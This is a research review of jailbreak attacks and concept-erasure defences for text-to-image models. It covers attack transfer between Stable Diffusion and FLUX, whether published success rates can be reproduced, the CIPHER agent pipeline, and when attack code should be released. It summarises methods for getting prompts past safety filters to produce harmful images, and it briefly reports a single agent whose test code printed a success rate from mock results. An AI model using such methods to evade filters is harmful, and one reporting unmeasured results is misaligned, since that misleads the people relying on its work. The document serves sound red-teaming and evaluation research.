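Prompts computed with CLIP can still work on FLUX. In *TEA*, NudeNet counted 72% of Ring-A-Bell attacks on the undefended FLUX.1-dev as successes, although some were probably false alarms. FLUX has a CLIP encoder alongside T5, which supplies a summary of the prompt, and a computed prompt may contain real words whose meaning T5 can encode. An undefended model is also an easier target than one with the concept erased.

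*Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* says that P4D relies on a second, undefended model, which limits the attack's use on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.

### Erasing the same concept from another model

Defences also have to be adapted to different models. ESD, UCE and MACE mainly change the cross-attention layers of Stable Diffusion, where the prompt influences the picture. *EraseAnything++* (2026) points out that FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers, because it processes text and image together. When researchers adapt the older methods to FLUX, part of the concept they are meant to remove tends to survive.

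Changing only the text encoder avoids that obstacle, but it doesn't always work. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) presents HiRM, which modifies CLIP and transfers to FLUX without further training. Diff-Q, which also edits the text encoder, had only limited success on FLUX. *TEA* moved encoders it had trained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 into FLUX, where attack success rates stayed well above those on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5.

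Closely related models give more similar results. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used their method, TICoE, to erase guns from three versions of Stable Diffusion.

| Version | Plain prompts | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4% | 10% | 4% | 31.1 |
| 1.5 | 0% | 2% | 4% | 30.9 |
| 2.0 | 0% | 4% | 2% | 33.9 |

The rates are consistent with a test of 50 prompts, in which case the largest gap, between 10% and 2%, would be five successes against one. Equally robust models could easily differ by that much by chance. The comparison with version 2.0 is more informative because that version uses a different text encoder from the other two. Still, the test covered only one method, one concept and three models from the same family, and the team had chosen the method's settings on version 1.5.

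Results for the erasure method CeFlune varied much more between models. Li and colleagues applied it separately to five models and measured how completely it removed six concepts. The average was 96.8% on both Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3, and 93.2% on FLUX, but only 76.8% on Stable Diffusion 2 and 74.6% on SDXL. Someone who had seen only the result for version 1.4 would have predicted the FLUX result fairly well but overestimated the SDXL result by about 22 percentage points.

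### When an open model disappears

Researchers can repeat a result on an open model for as long as somebody keeps the weights, but the official copy may not last. Runway, which helped develop Stable Diffusion, released version 1.5 on Hugging Face in October 2022 and deleted the page in August 2024. The deletion broke programs that downloaded the model from there, but other people had saved the files.

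Recent papers point to different copies of the model. *JailbreakDiffBench* links to one on the page of an individual user, Benjamin Paine, while Mustafa and colleagues cite a page named after the model. The copies may well be identical, and anyone with both files can check by comparing their checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Citing a web page alone doesn't establish that they are identical, because the page's owner can replace or delete the files.

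Papers can also be unclear about which model version they used. Mustafa and colleagues write that they compared attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their results table lists 1.5. The two versions are similar enough that the broad conclusions should hold for either, but someone who wants to rerun a particular prompt and seed needs to know which one was used.

### Hosted systems that change

When a company offers a model only as an online service, outsiders cannot save its weights, so they cannot repeat a test once the company retires the model, however carefully the original paper describes the test. In November 2025, OpenAI told developers that it would remove DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 from its API in May 2026. The SneakyPrompt paper had tested its attack on DALL·E 2, and the DACA paper had tested its attack on DALL·E 3.

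Filters can change while the model's name stays the same. Suppose an attack succeeds 60% of the time in March and 10% in September. The company may have improved its filters generally, replaced the image model, or blocked the published prompts in response to the paper. The March figure may also have been too high. The two rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the later failure doesn't prove that the original result was wrong.

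Recent results from Mustafa and colleagues will be hard to reproduce. They tried five kinds of hand-written rewording on Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, and report success rates between 49% and 74%. They don't give test dates or exact versions for the hosted systems, though they acknowledge that results may vary as developers update those systems. Their table includes Grok among the systems tested, but their text doesn't. They report 150 attempts for each attack, but four of the 20 rates don't match any whole number of successes out of 150.

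If researchers saved the prompts, pictures and times, they have still shown that the service released those pictures on that day. Other people can judge the pictures again, even though they can't generate new ones. The result can contradict a company's claim that its safeguards were working at the time, and it can show that a general type of attack deserves testing elsewhere. It is only weak evidence of how the same service behaves a year later.

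Researchers can make later comparisons more useful by sending the same plain harmful requests and harmless requests each time they test an attack. If the service starts refusing more of both kinds of request, its filters have probably become stricter in general, but a targeted fix is more likely if only the attack stops working. When comparing two attacks, researchers should alternate between them so that an unannounced change during the test affects both.

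Leaderboard maintainers have a good reason to prefer open models, even though most people use closed ones. *JailbreakDiffBench* tested only open models and left more advanced closed ones to future work.

### Does Stable Diffusion 1.4 still matter?

The *UnlearnDiffAtk* leaderboard tests erased versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, and most methods on Eval-Unlearn start from it too. This choice can be defended on practical grounds, since the model is small, its weights are public, and years of published results allow comparison. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (October 2026) reports using mainly version 1.4 for computational efficiency and testing only three concepts on FLUX. *TIDIER* (November 2026) tests its defence on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. A leaderboard that uses the same family of models at least tests the kind of defence many researchers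 are still developing.

Some findings also hold on other models. CeFlune removed concepts about as well from Stable Diffusion 3 as from 1.4, and the metaphor attack kept most of its effectiveness on newer models. If a defence fails on a small, well-understood model, developers have a reason to test it carefully before they trust it on a larger one.

Results from Stable Diffusion 1.4 may not hold for other models, because both attacks and defences depend on how a model is built. Tae and colleagues describe Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX as substantially different from the older design. In their retraining tests, MACE was the defence that held up best on version 1.4 but worst on FLUX.

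Old attacks may fail on a new model for reasons unrelated to safety, so their failure doesn't show that the model is robust. Jiang and colleagues found that attacks designed for Stable Diffusion rarely brought erased concepts back on FLUX, so the erased versions of FLUX would have looked robust if tested only with those attacks. They then designed an attack for FLUX, ReFlux, which brought the concepts back by training a 3.57-megabyte add-on to restore the model's attention to the erased words.

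A low attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.4 is weak evidence that the same defence would protect FLUX, and almost no evidence that it would protect a commercial service with its own filters. Maintainers could test how much of their ranking holds for a newer open model by applying a few of the listed defences to it and attacking each one with a search designed for that model.

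## Repeating published attack results

When an attack fails on a new model, the original result may still be correct for the old one. Checking that result requires repeating the original test, and researchers use "reproduce" for several different ways of doing this.

### Reproduction, replication and transfer

Reproduction means rerunning the original code, while replication means rebuilding the method from its description. A transfer test measures an existing attack under new rules.

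*Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares its own attack with three older ones, and reproduces each in a different way. It runs the official code without changes for ART, which uses language and vision models to look for innocent-sounding prompts that lead to harmful pictures. For Groot, it follows the method in the original paper. The third attack, FLIRT, has a language model write new prompts from earlier examples. FLIRT originally scored prompts only by how harmful the picture was, and often ended up with openly harmful prompts. The new paper keeps FLIRT's official starting prompts but replaces its scoring with a rule that matches the new attack.

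If the original code gives a much lower success rate on the same model and prompts, the published figure is in doubt. If a rebuilt version gives the lower rate, the paper's description may be incomplete. If FLIRT does badly under a rule it wasn't designed for, its published figure could still be accurate.

Many repeated results come from researchers presenting a rival attack, who have little reason to get the best out of an older method. They often change the protocol too. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents ICER, an attack in which a language model learns from its own earlier successes. The ICER team ran the 95 nudity prompts that Hsu and colleagues had released for Ring-A-Bell against Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its strongest setting. Hsu and colleagues had reported a success rate of 57.89%, counting a success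 if any of three versions of a prompt worked. The ICER team got 26.32%, even though it generated three pictures per prompt, which should have raised the rate. To count as a success, a picture also had to resemble the one that the original request produced. That rule probably explains much of the drop, since it cut the rate of another attack, PEZ, from 72.75% to 9.87%.

Some teams report that they could not repeat a result properly, as the UnlearnDiffAtk team did with UCE. Yang and colleagues wanted to compare SneakyPrompt with an attack by Javier Rando and others, which pads a forbidden request with harmless text. They found this manual method hard to reproduce at scale, so they tried only the examples printed in Rando's paper. These worked 33.3% of the time at first and 23.5% when reused. A few examples are weak evidence of how well the method would do on 200 new requests.

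### How CIPHER rebuilds an attack

In *CIPHER*, Sheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild eleven attacks on text-to-image models. They were not promoting an attack of their own, so they had no reason to leave the older ones weak. But they measure their system by how closely its results match the published figures, which gave them a reason to show close agreement.

CIPHER gives four language models separate jobs. The Planner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the paper and writes a specification covering the attacker's goal and access, the search method, the number of queries and the stopping rule. The Implementor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, turns the specification into code. The Auditor, GPT-5.3-Codex, checks the code against the specification and against the original code if that is public. If it finds a difference, it reports it to the Implementor, and the cycle repeats until the code passes or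 reaches the round limit.

The agents then build the test in the same way, including the target model, filters, judge and counting rule. Because the attack code is separate from the test, Sheng and colleagues can later run the same code under common rules. After a trial run, CIPHER compares the success rate with the published one. If the gap exceeds a set tolerance, a fourth model, GPT-5.5, searches the logs for faults and the agents rebuild the code. Attack code that passes its audit goes into a shared memory, and the agents can adapt parts of it for later papers.

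For nine of the attacks, this took an average of 13 minutes and 2.56 rounds of auditing. Across all eleven, people made 30 checks that changed nothing and five small fixes to settings or file paths. They spent about 28 minutes on each paper and rewrote no code.

A small comparison suggests that the whole pipeline is worth checking. When a single agent wrote a version of DACA in one pass, the attack code passed inspection. But the test code used existing or mock results and wasn't connected to an image generator, so the program could print a success rate without measuring anything.

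### How close the results came

R2A, from *Reason2Attack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), was the hardest attack to rebuild. It uses a language model trained to reason step by step about how to reword a forbidden request. The table gives the results for all eleven attacks, with the published figures as they appear in *CIPHER*. The figures for SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer and HTS are bypass rates, and the rest are attack success rates.

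| Attack | How it finds prompts | Public code | Published | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | Reinforcement learning | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| JailFuzzer | Language and vision models revise prompts | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| JPA | Gradient search | Yes | 90.9% | 91.1% |
| DiffZOO | Search using queries alone | Yes | 59.0% | 59.6% |
| DACA | Language model splits up the scene | Yes | 30.0% | 28.3% |
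| Ring-A-Bell | Genetic algorithm | Yes | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| MMA-Diffusion | Gradient search | Yes | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Low-Effort | Simple rewording | No | 71.5% | 71.8% |
| PGJ | Language model finds lookalike phrases | No | 100% | 92.8% |
| HTS | Trial-and-error search over tokens | No | 81.5% | 89.4% |
| R2A | Specially trained language model | No | 90.0% | 79.1% |

The average gap is 3.3 percentage points and the median is 1.7. The average is 1.4 points for the seven attacks with public code and 6.6 for the other four. The agents could read the original code for the seven, so those results fall somewhere between reproduction and replication. Only the other four test whether a paper's description is enough to repeat its results.

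The comparison supports publishing code, but it covers only eleven attacks. If code made no difference, a random choice of four of them would have an average gap this large only about 1.5% of the time. However, the attacks without code may be harder to rebuild for other reasons. Also, two of the attacks with code, SneakyPrompt and JailFuzzer, have published rates of 100%, which a working copy can match without matching the original in detail. Without these two, the average gap for attacks with code rises to 2.0 points.

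Sheng and colleagues blame the larger gaps on details missing from the papers. Their general list includes how the attack cleans up prompts, negative prompts (words that steer a picture away from something), random seeds, the sampler's schedule, the safety checker's weights and the judge's instructions. For PGJ, they also lacked the language model's settings, an internal checking step, the scoring thresholds and the original 1,000 prompts. For R2A, they lacked the trained language model and its training examples. These explanations are plausible, but the team did not vary the details one at a time to see which caused each gap.

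### Whether close agreement means a faithful copy

When CIPHER's agents repair an attack, the program keeps the new version only if its success rate is at least as close as the old version's to the published figure CIPHER is trying to match. This rule can narrow the average gap even if the repairs improve nothing. If both versions missed the published figure by independent random amounts from the same normal distribution, keeping the closer one would reduce the average gap by about 41%.

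The rule can also reject a correct repair. For example, if the published rate is 60% and fixing a real fault lowers the reproduced rate from 55% to 48%, CIPHER keeps the faulty version. This could easily happen if a mistake in the original experiment raised the published rate.

The agents may fix engineering faults, such as timeouts that silently remove samples, but may not change the core attack or tune its settings to match the published result. Three attacks still ended up more than seven points from their published results, so the repairs don't force agreement. But the permitted repairs also cover differences in how versions of a safety filter set their thresholds, which directly affect the success rate. Sheng and colleagues don't report the tolerance or the success rates before repair, so readers cannot tell how much of the agreement came from the repairs. A fairer test would hide the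 published figure until the agents had finished, and report that first result alongside any later ones.

A second problem is that *CIPHER* pairs several published figures with the wrong tests. For Ring-A-Bell, it lists 93.68% with SLD as the target, but Hsu and colleagues got that figure on Stable Diffusion without a defence. Against three increasingly strong settings of SLD, they got 91.58%, 61.05% and 42.11%. The rebuilt attack's 90.5% is therefore about one point below the right figure if the agents used the weakest setting, and about 48 points above it if they used the strongest.

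*CIPHER* describes R2A's 90% as a success rate for one attempt on I2P, but Zhang and colleagues tested 400 requests of their own and allowed up to six adversarial prompts for each, with four pictures per prompt. With a single adversarial prompt, their attack succeeded about 60% of the time. The agents didn't have the trained language model, so they could build only an untrained version of the attack. It scored 79.1%, while the closest equivalent in the original paper scored 49%. The rebuilt version's score may therefore be 30 points higher than the original's rather than 11 points lower, perhaps because it used different prompts or a better language model.

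The source of DACA's 30% is harder to trace. Deng and Chen tested DALL·E 3 and Midjourney and gave no success rate for Stable Diffusion. *JailbreakDiffBench* lists 30.00% for DACA on Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that is DACA's alignment score, and the match may be a coincidence.

These mistakes show a limit of the audit. It can check that the code follows the specification, but if the Planner has misread the paper, code that implements the wrong test can still pass.

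### Four versions of ICER

The best evidence of how much rebuilt attacks vary comes from an experiment on CIPHER's memory. Sheng and colleagues had the agents rebuild ICER, which was not one of the eleven attacks, from scratch four times. The language models, instructions and limits stayed the same, but the agents could draw on code from zero, three, six or nine earlier attacks. The success rates against the strongest setting of SLD were 45.3%, 49.7%, 54.1% and 57.0%, respectively.

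The ICER paper reports 57.37%, an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, so repeated runs of the original differed by about a point. Rebuilt versions differed by almost 12 points. If the team had built ICER only once and without any memory, its gap would have been larger than any of the eleven.

Sheng and colleagues attribute the rise to memory, and the results fit that explanation. Four different numbers would appear in rising order by chance about 4% of the time. But the team built only one version at each stage, so it's unclear how much four versions with the same memory would have varied. The 3.3-point average gap for the eleven main attacks also comes from one final version of each, and a second attempt might have given quite different gaps.

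In the memory experiment, Grok 4.7 also scored code quality on three other attacks. Memory raised the scores by 5% to 12%. A higher score from a language model is much weaker evidence of a faithful copy than matching the original code's results on the same prompts would be.

### Ten attacks on four models

Sheng and colleagues then ran the rebuilt attacks under the same protocol, leaving out R2A because its gap was above ten points. They made one attempt for each NSFW-200 prompt and used GPT-4o as the judge, given only the image. They counted refusals, blocked requests, timeouts and errors as failures.

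| Attack | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | GPT-image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DACA | 94.5% | 95.0% | 96.7% | 2.4% |
| HTS | 64.1% | 64.1% | 75.7% | 2.7% |
| PGJ | 63.5% | 69.6% | 86.7% | 0.0% |
| DiffZOO | 63.0% | 59.1% | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| Low-Effort | 62.2% | 63.1% | 91.1% | 1.9% |
| MMA-Diffusion | 60.3% | 59.7% | 52.7% | 0.8% |
| SneakyPrompt | 53.0% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
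| JailFuzzer | 50.3% | 55.2% | 67.4% | 1.1% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 49.7% | 50.3% | 60.2% | 3.1% |
| JPA | 49.7% | 50.0% | 53.0% | 3.3% |

No attack reached a 3.5% success rate on OpenAI's GPT-image-2. That is good evidence that these versions of the attacks rarely work on it on the first try. It is weaker evidence about the model itself, because the company's filters may have stopped most of the prompts, and an error counts the same as a refusal.

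The results for the open models lack a baseline because the table has no row for the original requests. Four very different attacks score between 49.7% and 53.0% on Stable Diffusion 1.4. If the original requests alone produced harmful pictures half the time, the four attacks would have added almost nothing.

The number of prompts is also uncertain. For seven of the attacks, every rate on the open models matches a whole number of successes out of 181, so 19 of the 200 prompts seem to have been invalid. DACA's 2.4% on GPT-image-2 isn't possible with 181 prompts, or with any other total from 171 to 200. So at least 11 more prompts seem to be missing from that result, even though the protocol counts refusals and errors in the total.

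### One attack under three protocols

The next table compares three attacks in their original tests, in CIPHER's copies of those tests, and under two common protocols. SD stands for Stable Diffusion and ASR for attack success rate.

| Attack | Published figure | CIPHER's copy of that test | CIPHER's common protocol | JailbreakDiffBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% bypass rate, SD 1.4 with its image checker | 100% bypass rate, SD 1.4 | 53.0% ASR, SD 1.4 | 7.0% ASR, SD 1.5 with two filters |
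| Ring-A-Bell | 93.7% ASR, SD without a defence | 90.5% ASR, listed as SLD | 49.7% ASR, SD 1.4 | 0.5% ASR, SD 1.5 with two filters |
| DACA | 30.0% ASR, SD 1.4, according to CIPHER | 28.3% ASR, SD 1.4 | 94.5% ASR, SD 1.4 | 8.25% ASR, SD 1.5 with two filters |

Repeated tests gave success rates within about three points of the published figures, while tests under the common protocols gave rates that differed from those figures by as much as 93 points. These results are compatible because repeating a test shows only that two teams get similar success rates for the same attack under the same conditions. It doesn't show how often the attack would succeed with other prompts, filters or judges.

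The model version explains almost none of the difference between the last two columns. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, CIPHER's rates were 54.7%, 50.3% and 95.0%, nearly the same as on version 1.4.

SneakyPrompt reports 100%, the share of requests for which its search found a prompt that passed the image checker and kept the request's meaning. CIPHER's 53.0% instead counts the requests for which GPT-4o classified a single final image as harmful. *JailbreakDiffBench* adds a prompt checker, which blocks most of the odd strings that SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell rely on.

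DACA's results are more puzzling, because GPT-4o judged the pictures under both common protocols. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it found a harmful picture for 95% of the prompts in CIPHER's test, but in only about one in seven of the pictures that got past the filters in *JailbreakDiffBench*. The choice of requests probably explains part of this difference. Annotators for *JailbreakDiffBench* classified all of NSFW-200 as sexual content, but sexual content makes up only an eighth of the benchmark's own attack test. The image checker, different instructions for the judge, or a different language model rewriting the requests could explain the rest. Researchers could settle much of this by having both versions of the judge label the same pictures.

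The order of the attacks is more consistent between tests than their rates. Five attacks appear in both common tests, and on Stable Diffusion 1.5, eight of the ten possible pairs are in the same order in both. DACA ranks first and Ring-A-Bell last in each test.

The results don't agree this closely under every protocol. Zhang and colleagues tested older attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a text classifier and an image filter. SneakyPrompt succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as in CIPHER's test. But PGJ's success rate was only 13%, compared with 63.5% in CIPHER's test, so it ranked below SneakyPrompt instead of above it. This order depended partly on the number of queries, since SneakyPrompt could make many per request and PGJ only one.

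### What a paper needs to report

These cases suggest a minimum list for anyone who publishes an attack result:

- The exact model file and its checksum, with the name and settings of any defence. "SLD" alone covers success rates from 42% to 92% for Ring-A-Bell.
- The original requests, the adversarial prompts and the number of each that count towards the rate. CIPHER's agents had to test PGJ without its 1,000 prompts.
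- The version, instructions and settings of any language model that writes the prompts, and its weights if the researchers trained it.
- The number of queries and pictures allowed for each request, and the rule for stopping. Without these, a reader can mistake R2A's result for a single-attempt rate.
- Every filter, with its version, threshold and place in the pipeline.
- The judge's version, instructions and threshold, and whether the picture has to match the request.
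- The sampler, number of steps, guidance, negative prompt and seeds, together with the type of GPU, the precision and the batch size, since the same seed can give different pictures.
- The outcome of every run, with refusals, blocked pictures and errors listed separately.
- The success rate of the original requests without an attack.
- The results of several complete runs, including any new search for prompts. The ICER team did this, which is why its 57.37% can be compared with rebuilt versions.

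A paper's text and tables also need to agree. Mustafa and colleagues name two versions of Stable Diffusion for the Low-Effort attack, so CIPHER's agents had to choose between them. The published 71.5% is an average over three image classifiers for only one of the paper's rewording strategies.

Besides the code, the most useful things for researchers to keep are probably the generated images and the verdict on each, because other people can then apply a new judge or counting rule. The prompts and settings matter more to someone testing a new defence.

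### Releasing attack code

A complete release of this kind would also give everyone a working attack. Researchers have a good reason to publish their code, since CIPHER's agents came closer to the published figures when they had it. But the same code can help people who want to make illegal or abusive images and could not write the attack themselves.

Sheng and colleagues plan to make CIPHER's main program, the common test software, documentation and cleaned-up settings files available to everyone. The rebuilt attacks and adversarial prompts will first go through a risk review. The review will cover how easily someone could misuse the code, whether it works on many models, and whether other people could still check the results without the dangerous parts. For high-risk code, the team will either remove those parts or share the code only with verified academic researchers who request it. The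 team also intends to revisit its decisions as models and policies change.

*Mind the Gap* plans to publish the core of its attack under a research-only licence, but to withhold its lists of euphemisms, the harmful source prompts and any scripts aimed at commercial services. Outsiders could inspect the method, but they would have to ask for the missing files to repeat the published test. Deng and Chen were more open. They published DACA's code, their harmful requests and some of the prompts that worked, and reported their findings to the parties affected.

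CIPHER's results weaken the case for withholding code. Its agents rebuilt the Low-Effort attack to within 0.3 points in less than seven minutes, using only the paper. HTS had no public code either, and the rebuilt version had a higher bypass rate than the original. Anyone with similar agents could presumably do the same, so withholding code may delay a capable attacker only briefly. It probably still stops people who would run a finished program but wouldn't build one. Withholding trained weights is a stronger barrier, since the agents could not recover R2A's language model. But their untrained version still succeeded 79.1% of the time.

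The risk also depends on the target. Code that gets past an open model's filters adds little danger, because users can already switch those filters off. A script that works against a popular online service gives people something they could not otherwise get, at least until the company responds. It makes sense to share code for open models more freely, and to hold back scripts for online services until the company has had time to act.

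Restricted access lets authors decide who may check their work. They may turn down a critic, or stop answering requests when a student leaves. They could reduce this problem by publishing the verdict for each prompt and checksums of the withheld files, and by giving the files to an independent group, such as a leaderboard's maintainers, to run the test. Outsiders could then confirm, without receiving the files, that the group had tested the original attack.
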